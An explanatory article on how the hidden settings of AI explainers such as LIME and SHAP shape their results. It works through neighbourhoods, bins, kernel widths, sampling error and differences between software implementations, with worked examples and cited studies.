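# How the hidden choices inside AI explainers shape their explanations

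## What an explainer does and which choices it makes

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it deals with models learned from data, such as one that estimates the chance of flu from a patient's record. Such a model may consist of a thousand decision trees or millions of learned numbers, and a person who reads through them learns very little about any one output. Some researchers therefore train only models that are simple enough to read. Others leave the model as it is and write a separate program, called an explainer, to account for what it does.

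An explainer treats the trained model as a function $f$. Its input $x$ is a list of features (an age, a temperature, the words of a message) and its output $f(x)$ is a number, often a probability. Anyone with access to the model can query it by supplying an input and reading the output, then changing the input and trying again. A post-hoc explanation is one that an explainer computes after training, by a procedure separate from the model. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate local explanations, which concern a single output, from global explanations, which concern the model as a whole. Many explainers return attributions, one number per feature for its contribution to the output. For a patient whom the model classes as having flu, the attributions might be positive for sneezing and headache and negative for the absence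 of fatigue.

Two explainers, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), come up constantly in this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs of $f$ around one input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides an output among the features by their Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is what it adds on average over all the orders in which features can be added. Lundberg and Lee also proposed treating any explanation of an output as a model itself, which is helpful here because someone has to choose a model's settings.

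### The common recipe

Explainers that work by querying the model mostly follow the same steps.

1. Choose the features to speak about. These need not be the numbers that the model computes with. For text, LIME uses the presence or absence of each word, and for images the presence or absence of patches of similar pixels (superpixels). The choice limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro": no list of present and absent patches can convey that rule.
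2. Draw perturbations, which are altered copies of the input. The explainer deletes some words, greys out some patches, or swaps a patient's temperature for another patient's.
3. Query the model on each perturbation and record the output.
4. Summarise the recorded outputs. One way is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates $f$ on the perturbations. Another is to average how much the output changes when a feature goes missing.
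5. Show the largest numbers. LIME on text keeps at most $K$ words, and the user never sees the weights of the rest.

The third step takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain an output of a 1,000-tree model with 5,000 perturbations, and about ten minutes to explain one output of Google's Inception image network. Even thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different perturbations, so an explainer normally tries a small random share of them.

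Some explainers don't compare outputs for altered inputs. Gradient methods, for example, compute how steeply the output rises with each feature, which requires access to the inside of the model. They still have to choose the points at which to take the gradient.

### The surrogate objective

When the summary is a surrogate model, the task has a compact mathematical form:

$$g^{*}=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N_{x_0}}\left[\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^{2}\right]$$

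Here $x_0$ is the input to explain and $z$ is a perturbation of it. $N_{x_0}$ is the neighbourhood, the probability distribution from which the perturbations are drawn. $f(z)$ is the model's output for the perturbation and $g(z)$ is the surrogate's. Squaring the gap between them stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling, and makes one large miss count more than several small ones. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the neighbourhood. $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, such as all linear functions with at most ten non-zero coefficients, and "arg min" means the member of $G$ with the smallest average. That member is $g^{*}$, and its coefficients are the explanation.

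The neighbourhood can be defined in many ways. LIME draws perturbations both near the input and far from it, then multiplies each squared gap by a weight that falls with distance. The draws and weights together define $N_{x_0}$. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses a simpler version for yes-or-no features, in which the probability of a perturbation is proportional to $e^{-\sigma k}$, where $k$ is the number of features on which it differs from $x_0$. Every possible input is equally likely when $\sigma=0$, while each further difference multiplies the probability by about 0.14 when $\sigma=2$. The user chooses $\sigma$ to set how local the explanation should be.

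*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight widely used explainers, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all approximate $f$ in this way and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the gap between $f$ and the approximation.

### Sampling, fitting and the measure of importance

An explainer makes three kinds of choices. Sampling choices determine which inputs the model receives. Fitting choices determine what kind of summary the explainer makes of the outputs, and under which constraints. The choice of importance measure determines which number the explainer then shows the user. A function of one variable is enough to illustrate all three.

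Let $f(x)=x^2$ and let the input to explain be $x_0=1$. The surrogate is a straight line, and the neighbourhood is an interval from $a$ to $b$ in which all values are equally likely. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, and on an interval this works out to

$$\text{slope}=a+b .$$

Over the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the slope is 2, which is also the true steepness of the curve at $x=1$. Over the interval from 0 to 1, it is 1. The choice of interval is a sampling choice, and here it makes the feature look twice as influential in one case as in the other, even though both intervals contain the input and each line is the best available for its interval.

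Changing how the line is fitted also changes the explanation, even when the interval stays from 0 to 1. The best line on that interval is $g(x)=x-\tfrac{1}{6}$, which gives about 0.83 at $x=1$, where the model gives 1. One could reasonably require an explanation of an output to reproduce that output. Koriche and colleagues impose this condition, which they call anchoring, but LIME does not. If the line has to pass through $(1,1)$, the best slope over the same interval rises from 1 to 1.25.

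The same line can give different attributions depending on how importance is measured. The slope gives the change in output per unit of the feature. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee multiply the slope by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For the line $g(x)=x-\tfrac{1}{6}$ at $x=1$, with an average of 0.5, the attribution is $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$. Multiplying the slope by the value itself would give 1, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. Zero may be meaningful, such as no previous loans, or it may only reflect how somebody coded the data.

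Explainers that average instead of fitting a surrogate have the same issue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1, by averaging gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline is the reference input with which the method compares the explained one. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature receives one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second feature changes along the line. Both results are correct, but they explain the output relative to different baselines.

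Other researchers divide the choices differently. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explainers by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse (such as a single prediction or the model's error over a dataset), and how they summarise each feature's influence. The options can be combined freely, and the researchers built more than 60 new explainers by mixing them. Sarpong and Commey count five choices. The lists overlap heavily. For example, choosing what to put in place of a missing feature is a sampling choice in the terms used above, since it determines which inputs reach the model.

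### Target quantity and sampling error

The slopes of 2 and 1 are what an explainer would return if it could try every point of its interval. The number that an explainer would return with unlimited samples is its target quantity. A real run uses a finite number $m$ of perturbations and replaces the average in the objective by

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)^{2}.$$

The gap between the result of such a run and the target quantity is the sampling error.

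If a run draws only two perturbations from the same interval, 0 to 1, it fits a line through two points of the curve $x^2$, and the slope of that line is the sum of their positions. A run that draws 0.2 and 0.6 returns 0.8, and a run that draws 0.5 and 0.9 returns 1.4, though the target quantity is 1 in both cases. With more perturbations, the results get closer to the target. A typical run is off by about 0.03 with 100 perturbations and by about 0.003 with 10,000. Adding more perturbations from this interval will not bring the slope to 2, because 2 is the target quantity of a different neighbourhood.

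Increasing the number of samples is a practical way to find out why two settings of an explainer give different results. If the difference fades, it was sampling error, and more computing time will reduce it. If the difference settles at a fixed size above zero, the settings have different target quantities, and somebody has to decide which one to estimate.

Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for explanations based on Shapley values. They sort 24 algorithms by how each removes features, which defines the quantity, and by how each estimates that quantity with a manageable amount of computing. These estimates commonly use random draws. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) lists a range of post-hoc explainers that sample rows from a dataset to save time. Sampling error can also be zero, as in a SHAP algorithm for tree models that Chen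 and colleagues class as free of both bias and variance. It returns the same attributions on every run, but they still depend on the rows that supply values for the removed features.

Some choices affect both the target quantity and the number of samples needed to estimate it. In the work of Koriche and colleagues, a larger $\sigma$ concentrates the neighbourhood around the input, which changes the target quantity. It also raises the number of samples that the faster of their two algorithms needs for its accuracy guarantee, roughly in proportion to $e^{2\sigma}$.

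An explainer may precisely estimate a quantity that doesn't suit the user's purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the questions people usually bring to several families of methods with the quantities those methods estimate. Gradients and surrogate fits estimate local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes as the input changes. SHAP estimates an average over coalitions (sets of features kept at their real values while the others are replaced), and this average depends on the analyst's baseline.

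### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate model matches the explained model on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the lack of it by

$$D_{\mu}(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\left[\big(g(z)-f(z)\big)^{2}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs on which one compares the two. It looks like the surrogate objective, but $\mu$ need not be the neighbourhood that the explainer used for fitting. For the two lines fitted to $x^2$ the difference is considerable:

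| Line fitted over | Slope | Mean squared gap over 0.9 to 1.1 | Mean squared gap over 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 2 | 0.000009 | 0.198 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |

Each line has higher fidelity on its own set of inputs, so a fidelity figure means little without the set it was measured on. A single figure can also hide a poor fit where it matters most. As Burger notes, the overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps in each region, so a surrogate can score well across a wide neighbourhood and still fit badly in the small region around the explained input. A faithful surrogate also reproduces the model's errors, so high fidelity doesn't show that the model is right about the world.

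An explanation is stable if it changes little when the explainer runs again or when its input changes slightly. Repeated runs usually differ because of sampling error. *Green LIME* (2025) traces LIME's varying results to its random draws, which differ from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Fixing the seed makes the runs agree but doesn't reduce the sampling error, so every run repeats the same error.

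For small changes of input, Sarpong and Commey give a standard measure, the largest change in the attributions within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\sup_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\|,$$

where $\phi(f,x)$ is the list of attributions for the input $x$. A low value is not always good news. An explainer that fits its line over 0 to 1 whatever the input may be returns a slope of 1 everywhere and scores a perfect zero. One that fits over a narrow interval centred on the input returns a slope of $2x_0$, which moves by 0.02 when the input moves by 0.01. It is the less stable of the two, and it is so because the steepness of $x^2$ really does change from one point to the next.

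## LIME on tables: bins, kernel width and the fitted line

When LIME explains a row of a table, its kernel width sets how fast a perturbation's weight falls with distance from the row. It therefore sets how wide a region the fitted line has to cover, as the interval did for $x^2$. The number of bins into which LIME sorts each feature matters as much, because LIME measures distance by counting bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for what LIME returns under given settings, so one can calculate how a setting affects an explanation instead of guessing from repeated runs.

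### The default procedure

With its default settings, the Python package LIME explains one row of a table with $d$ numeric features in the following steps.

1. LIME cuts each feature's range into $p=4$ bins at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds about a quarter of the rows. It records the mean and standard deviation of the values in every bin.
2. To make a perturbation, it picks one bin per feature at random, all bins being equally likely. Inside that bin it draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the parts outside the bin cut off.
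3. It queries the model on the new row of numbers.
4. It recodes the perturbation as zeros and ones: $z_j=1$ if feature $j$ landed in the same bin as the explained row, and $z_j=0$ if it landed in another.
5. It gives the perturbation the weight $\pi=e^{-k/(2w^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of features that landed in another bin and $w$ is the kernel width.
6. After 5,000 perturbations, it fits a linear function of the $z_j$ to the outputs by ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients.

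A user might read from the coefficients, for instance, that an age between 28 and 37 adds 0.12 to the output. Garreau and von Luxburg think such statements about ranges made LIME popular.

Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's source code, differs from this description in that it picks each bin with probability proportional to the number of training rows in it. For quartiles, this makes little difference unless many rows share a value. The package also limits an explanation to ten features by default, a selection step that the theory leaves out.

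The model receives the drawn numbers, but the linear function receives only the zeros and ones, so a value just across a bin's edge counts as no closer than one at the far end of the range. Rows in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling error, even where the model's outputs for them differ. Nearly identical rows can get quite different explanations if a bin edge separates them.

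### What the coefficients converge to

The theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg covers any model with bounded outputs and assumes no ridge penalty. As the number of perturbations grows, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j=c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)]+\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x)]\right\},\qquad c=\frac1p+\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)e^{-1/(2w^2)}.$$

Here $x$ is a random perturbation before weighting, and the limit is LIME's target quantity.

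The theorem also gives the number of perturbations that guarantees a given accuracy, but that number is far too high to be practical. For ten features, four bins and outputs between −1 and 1, it is more than $10^{16}$. In the experiments, 5,000 were enough for the results to centre on the formula. Leaving out the penalty rarely matters, because the total squared error over thousands of perturbations is much larger than the penalty unless the kernel is very narrow.

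With a very wide kernel, all weights approach 1 and the formula shrinks to

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the row's bin}]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Big).$$

This simplifies to the mean output when feature $j$ is in the row's bin, minus the mean output when it is in any other bin. The other features range over the whole table in both averages, so neither average is local.

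The default kernel is not far from this limit. The code sets $w=0.75\sqrt d$. The least similar perturbation LIME can draw misses the row's bin on all $d$ features. Its weight is $e^{-d/(1.125d)}=e^{-0.89}$, or about 0.41, for any $d$, compared with 1 for a perturbation that matches the row's bin on every feature.

### Changing the number of bins

Suppose the model's mean output is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four quartiles of some feature, and the row lies in the third. The overall mean is 2.5, so with a wide kernel the coefficient is $\tfrac43(3-2.5)$, or 0.67. With two bins, the means become 1.5 and 3.5, the row lies in the upper bin, and the coefficient is $2(3.5-2.5)=2$. It triples because the fourth quartile, which has the highest outputs, moves from the comparison group into the row's bin.

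The number of bins can also change the order of the features. Suppose a second feature has means of 2, 2, 4 and 2 across its quartiles, and the row is again in the third. Its coefficient is 2 with four bins and 1 with two. The first feature's coefficients are 0.67 and 2, so the second feature ranks higher with four bins but lower with two.

The first feature's coefficient also jumps at a bin's edge. It is $\tfrac43(2-2.5)=-0.67$ for a row in the feature's second quartile and +0.67 for a row in its third, although the mean output rises steadily from one quartile to the next. Two rows on either side of the median may therefore have almost the same output and still get coefficients of opposite sign.

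Garreau and von Luxburg found a case in which the choice of bins wipes out an explanation. They took a linear model of ten features, with training values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a row near the middle. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. If the row falls in the third bin, LIME's coefficient is the model's own coefficient times

$$2.5-\frac{-7.5-2.5+7.5}{3}\approx 3.33 .$$

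With five bins, the row falls in the central bin and the bins on either side balance each other, so the multiplier is zero. In the experiment, all ten LIME coefficients dropped to nearly zero, whatever the model's coefficients were.

They regard this as a defect, since changing the bins should not erase a feature that matters. The zero is also defensible, because SHAP's attribution for a linear model is also close to zero when the row's value is near the average. On that view, the four-bin result is the odd one, because a row near the middle gets a large positive or negative multiplier depending on its side of the median.

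Bins can also make the line's fit look better than it is. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the line reproduces. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a test of SHAP and LIME, reports that the median $R^2$ rose to 0.620 when LIME's own bins were switched back on, but the line then explained binned features instead of raw ones.

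### A sign that depends on the kernel width

The smallest useful example for the kernel width has two features with two bins each. The output is 1 when both features are in the row's bins, 0 when only one is, and 2 when neither is.

The weights multiply across features, so LIME behaves as if each feature landed in the row's bin independently with probability

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2w^2)}} .$$

The first coefficient is again a difference between two averages. When the first feature matches, the average output is $q\cdot1+(1-q)\cdot0=q$. When it does not, the average is $q\cdot0+(1-q)\cdot2=2-2q$. The coefficient is therefore $3q-2$, and by symmetry the second feature has the same coefficient. Both are positive for kernel widths below about 0.85 and negative above that.

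| Kernel width $w$ | $q$ | Coefficient of each feature | $R^2$ of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | +0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1.06 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1.22 | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.18 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME mostly compares the row with perturbations that differ in one feature. The output drops from 1 to 0 in these, so being in the row's bin appears to raise the output. A wider kernel gives more weight to perturbations that differ in both features, where the output is 2, so being in the row's bin appears to lower it. This reversal comes from the kernel width, not from sampling error.

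The two middle rows of the table show different values for LIME's default kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is 1.22 for two features. The code uses $0.75\sqrt d$, which is 1.06. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, gives the default of the R version as $\sqrt d$, or 1.41. All three widths produce a negative sign in this example, but the phrase "the default kernel width" alone doesn't identify which value a report used.

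The $R^2$ column shows that, at the package's default, the line reproduces about 3 per cent of the variation, so we can learn very little about the model from its slope. The package returns $R^2$ with the explanation, so a user who looks at it has a reason to distrust the coefficients.

Sign changes also occur with trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a model that predicts from similarity to known cases, on data about wines. They ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths, and the coefficient of one of the first four features changed sign as the width grew. Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data in which the target rises and falls like a wave along one feature. At one row, LIME's line had a slope of −4.5 with a width of 0.08, which matches the forest's local behaviour, but the slope averaged +0.64 with a width of 2.

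When the kernel is very narrow, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients toward zero. Nearly all the weight then lies on perturbations that fall in the same bins as the row, and the remaining errors are so small that the penalty outweighs them. Garreau and von Luxburg report that the coefficients go to zero as the width shrinks, whereas in the two-feature example the formula without a penalty goes to 1. With 5,000 perturbations and a penalty of 1 on the two coefficients, each coefficient is roughly 0.3 for $w=0.25$ and below 0.01 for $w=0.2$. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, observed the same distortion on a one-feature curve. They argue for dropping the penalty because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise.

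Garreau and von Luxburg recommend keeping the kernel wide to avoid the region where coefficients vanish and change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. This is sound advice for someone who wants steady coefficients, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the model does near the row, because the wide kernel hides that behavior in the two-feature example.

### Linear models, unused features and decision trees

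The theoretical results for LIME are better when the model is simple. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's coefficient times a number that depends only on the bins, not on the kernel width. This improves on the earlier result in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). That paper analysed a version of LIME with weights based on straight-line distance, in which a badly chosen width could make an important feature disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model. Kopper tested LIME on a linear regression with coefficients 4, −3 and 5, and recovered them closely at every width except the very smallest.

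LIME also works well on additive models, which sum one function per feature. Each coefficient then depends only on its own feature's function. For any bounded model, LIME gives features the model never uses a coefficient of zero, up to sampling error. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine-quality model that ignored its last six features.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, nevertheless criticise LIME for giving importance to irrelevant features. The dispute turns on what "irrelevant" means. They consider a model that follows one of two rules, depending on the sign of a sixth feature:

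$$f(x)=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6<0,\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0.\end{cases}$$

For a row with negative $x_6$, the third and fourth features do not affect the output. But the model uses them for other inputs, so the guarantee about unused features does not apply.

The closed form shows that LIME does badly here, because it nearly averages the two rules although only one of them produced the output. Suppose that the table has only these six features and that zero is the median of the sixth. At the package's default kernel width, the first two features get 52 per cent of the coefficients they would have if their rule applied everywhere, and the third and fourth get 48 per cent of theirs.

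A similar problem arises with decision trees, which divide the table into rectangular boxes and give one output per box. Take two features with four bins each, and a tree whose output is 1 when both features are in their third bin and 0 otherwise. Consider a row in the third bin of the first feature and the first bin of the second. The output is 0 and stays 0 if either value moves to a neighbouring bin, so we would expect both coefficients to be zero. At the package's default kernel width, LIME returns +0.22 for the first feature and −0.11 for the second. For a row inside the box where the output is 1, both coefficients are +0.34.

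The first feature gets credit because the row lines up with the distant box along that axis and, by LIME's distance measure, the box is only one step away. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this effect on a trained tree. It carries over to random forests because the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. They expect the effect to be less visible in tables with many features, where these alignments are rarer, and suggest that basing the weights on more than matching bins might reduce it.

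### Programs that share the name

All of this applies only to the Python package. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many published modifications of LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* and describe their number as potentially overwhelming. Even users who avoid these modifications and install something labelled LIME can end up with different procedures.

The manual for the R port, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025), lists four quantile bins and 5,000 perturbations, as in Python, but the port calculates weights differently. In its source file, *R/a_dataframe.R*, the default weight is 1 minus the Gower distance, which for numeric features averages the differences between raw values after dividing each by the feature's range. The code still computes a kernel width of $0.75\sqrt d$, but applies it only if the user switches to another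 distance. Someone who tries several kernel widths with the default distance, without knowing this, will see only random variation and might wrongly conclude that the explanation is robust.

The port has also changed over time, so the same R code can give different explanations before and after an update. According to the change log from tidymodels, the group of R packages that includes the port, version 0.4 made the Gower distance the default, and version 0.5.0 in 2019 changed the ridge penalty to match Python's.

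Other programs differ more from the original LIME. *Local Interpretation (LIME)* in RapidMiner, a data-analysis platform, draws values uniformly between each feature's minimum and maximum, uses no bins, and lets the user choose the local model. Its suggested kernel width is $0.2\sqrt d$, which is derived from LIME, according to its documentation. TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit, starts with 300 samples and discards those below a proximity threshold. If the first attempt doesn't produce a usable set, by default it may spread its perturbations more widely.

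DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* calls the Python package but sets the kernel width to 25, the package's value for text. At this width, with ten features, even a perturbation that shares no bin with the explained instance gets a weight of 0.99. In the two-feature example, DIANNA's width gives −0.50, while the package's default gives −0.17. InterpretML's *LimeTabular* also wraps the Python package and passes on the user's settings.

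| Program | Treatment of numbers | What lowers a perturbation's weight | Default width | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python package | 4 quartile bins | features in other bins | $0.75\sqrt d$ | 5,000 |
| R port | 4 quantile bins | Gower distance on raw values | not in use | 5,000 |
| RapidMiner | raw values | Euclidean distance | $0.2\sqrt d$ (optional) | user's choice |
| TrustyAI | clusters of similar values | distance, with a cut-off | 0.5 | 300 |
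| DIANNA | 4 quartile bins | features in other bins | 25 | 5,000 |

The widths in the table are not on a common scale, because a width of 0.5 means something different when distance is based on bins than when it is based on raw values. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two more R packages, localModel, which makes new bins for every row it explains, and iml, which doesn't use bins.

### Tuning the kernel width

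Several researchers have tried to choose the kernel width from the data. Without bins, a narrow kernel gives a line that fits the model closely near the row, but few perturbations carry much weight, so the coefficients vary from run to run. A wider kernel makes the coefficients more stable but worsens the fit.

Kopper tested different kernel widths on a simulated model in which one feature's slope was known to be 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right local slope. Below 0.1 the coefficients varied widely over 100 repeated fits, and above 0.7 they moved towards the average slope over the feature's whole range. The range of good widths was narrower when the model's shape was more complicated. Goodness of fit alone cannot identify the good widths, Kopper points out, because an extremely narrow kernel fits a single point perfectly with almost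 any line. Kopper suggests using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable.

In OptiLIME, the method of Visani and colleagues, the user sets a target for $R^2$, and the program searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it. Each trial width's score equals its $R^2$ up to the target and falls by the amount of any overshoot beyond it, so the score peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. The search relies on $R^2$ falling steadily as the kernel widens, which the researchers confirmed on a toy curve with one feature.

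They then set a target of 0.9 and explained a model of death risk trained on 14,407 people from NHANES I, an American health survey. For one person, going from age 65 to 66 raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points. For another, going from 49 to 50 raised it by 0.79. The program had to pick a narrower kernel for the second person, probably because the model was more curved there, and the explanation was less stable. The two figures therefore describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so comparing them means comparing the kernel widths as well as the people. The search took about two minutes per person on a laptop.

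In the two-feature example, a target $R^2$ of 0.9 leads to a width of about 0.36 and a coefficient of +0.93, whereas the package's default width gives −0.17. Tuning can thus reverse an explanation, and here the tuned coefficient has the sign that describes the model near the row. Contrary to the assumption of a steady fall, however, $R^2$ in this example drops to zero at a width of 0.85 and then rises towards 0.18. This doesn't affect the result for a target of 0.9, but two quite different widths would meet a target of 0.1, and their coefficients would have opposite signs.

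In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin argue that a fixed target for $R^2$ makes the trade-off too rigid. Their method, AutoLIME, solves two nested problems. The inner problem is the ordinary LIME fit for a given kernel width, and the outer problem is to find the width that minimises the total of the fitted line's errors, after rescaling them and limiting the influence of the largest. Instead of a target for $R^2$, the user sets the point at which that limit begins.

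In a test on a small neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk, AutoLIME set $\kappa$ to 0.256 where the network was almost linear and to 3.377 where it was strongly curved. A larger $\kappa$ means a narrower neighbourhood, and the equivalent values of $w$ are about 1.40 and 0.38. The neighbourhood was therefore wide where a line fits well and narrow where it does not, as one would want.

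On a fixed scale, the neighbourhood shrank by a factor of about 1.8. The rest of the apparent 3.6-fold change arose because AutoLIME measures distance relative to the spread of the samples, and the researchers drew the samples twice as widely in the second case.

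## LIME's random samples: where they fall and how many are drawn

LIME draws random perturbations and then weights them, and the kernel width sets how much each one counts. Drawing them requires two more choices, which distribution to sample from and how many samples to take. In ordinary LIME, the distribution affects the quantity being estimated, while the number of samples affects only the sampling error. Some proposed fixes change both at once, which makes an improved score hard to interpret.

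### Sampling near the decision boundary

Suppose a model outputs 1 (fever) for temperatures above 38 °C and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for a patient at 37 °C. If an explainer draws temperatures evenly between 36.5 and 37.5, every output is 0, and the fitted line is flat. If it draws them between 37.5 and 38.5, half of the outputs are 1, and the slope is 1.5 per degree. The flat line correctly shows that a small change in temperature wouldn't affect the output, but the steep line identifies temperature as a feature that could change the label, which is probably closer to what a doctor wants to know.

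Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a surrogate for a classifier should describe the nearest part of the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels. Sampling around the row may not produce both labels, as in the fever example. They studied LIME on raw values instead of bins. This version draws each feature from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole table, so only the weights depend on the explained row. (LIME can also centre the draws on the row, as *Green LIME* does.)

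In one experiment, LIME explained a random forest's predictions for three points in different parts of the half-moons dataset, which has 1,000 artificial points that form two crescents. LIME's three fitted boundaries had similar slopes that followed the overall shape of the data, although the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

Their alternative, called Local Surrogate, searches in growing spheres around the row until it finds an input with the other label. It then draws new inputs evenly from a sphere around that input and fits a linear model to their labels.

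To compare the methods, they drew test points from a small ball around the explained row and measured how well the surrogate separated the model's two classes there. They scored this by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The explained models were random forests, and the four real datasets covered breast cancer, credit card defaults, online news and tennis matches.

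| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons, reducing the kernel width helps nearly as much as moving the samples, but it helps little on the real datasets, even with the width chosen for the best performance on each one.

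The AUC suits the new method because it measures how well a surrogate separates the classes. It doesn't measure whether the coefficients are the right size, since doubling them all leaves the ranking unchanged. It also requires both classes inside the ball, so it can't be used to evaluate a surrogate for a row far from the boundary. Laugel and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Random draws, distance and the explained row

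*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) identifies three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draws, settings such as the distance over which LIME samples, and the row it explains.

The main experiment used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions using the first three features, and inside each region the label depended on a particular set of three features. The researchers trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one row from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

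The features LIME selected varied from run to run because of sampling error. But LIME also tended to select the features that separate the regions, even where other features determined the label, because of the quantity it estimates. For a row in one such region, the researchers cut the standard deviation of the draws to a tenth, and LIME then selected the three features that mattered there. The same change helped when a gradient-boosted model replaced the forest, but LIME still selected one of the features that separate the regions.

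The test of the third source used a text classifier that separates posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92 per cent accuracy. LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post, but mostly uninformative words for another. The classifier may really rely on those uninformative words, so the result isn't necessarily a fault in LIME.

The researchers also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They consider LIME trustworthy here because the selected features, which included race and age, barely changed between runs and were the same for two high-risk defendants. The agreement between runs suggests a small sampling error, but the agreement between defendants is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because LIME also gave similar lines for the three half-moons points, where the model's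 behaviour differed.

The sampling error can also depend on which row is being explained. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber ran LIME on a model of Boston house prices, 100 times for the average row and 100 times for an artificial row with every feature at its maximum. The coefficients varied more for the extreme row, probably because few samples fall near it.

### Why close-ranked features keep changing places

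A LIME coefficient behaves roughly like an average over independent draws. The variance of an average of $n$ draws is the variance of one draw divided by $n$, so the typical error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single draw's contribution. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Theorems in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) show the same pattern: the number of samples that guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

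The order of the features can take many more draws to settle than the coefficients. Suppose two features have target coefficients of 0.50 and 0.49, with independent errors and $s=1$ for each. After 5,000 draws, each coefficient is typically off by 0.014, or about 3 per cent, and looks settled. But the difference between them is typically off by 0.02, twice the true difference. About 31 per cent of runs put the two features in the wrong order, and two runs disagree about the order 43 per cent of the time. Reducing the share of wrong orders to 5 per cent takes about 54,000 draws. It would take four times as many if the true difference were half as large, and no number of draws would settle the order if the coefficients were equal.

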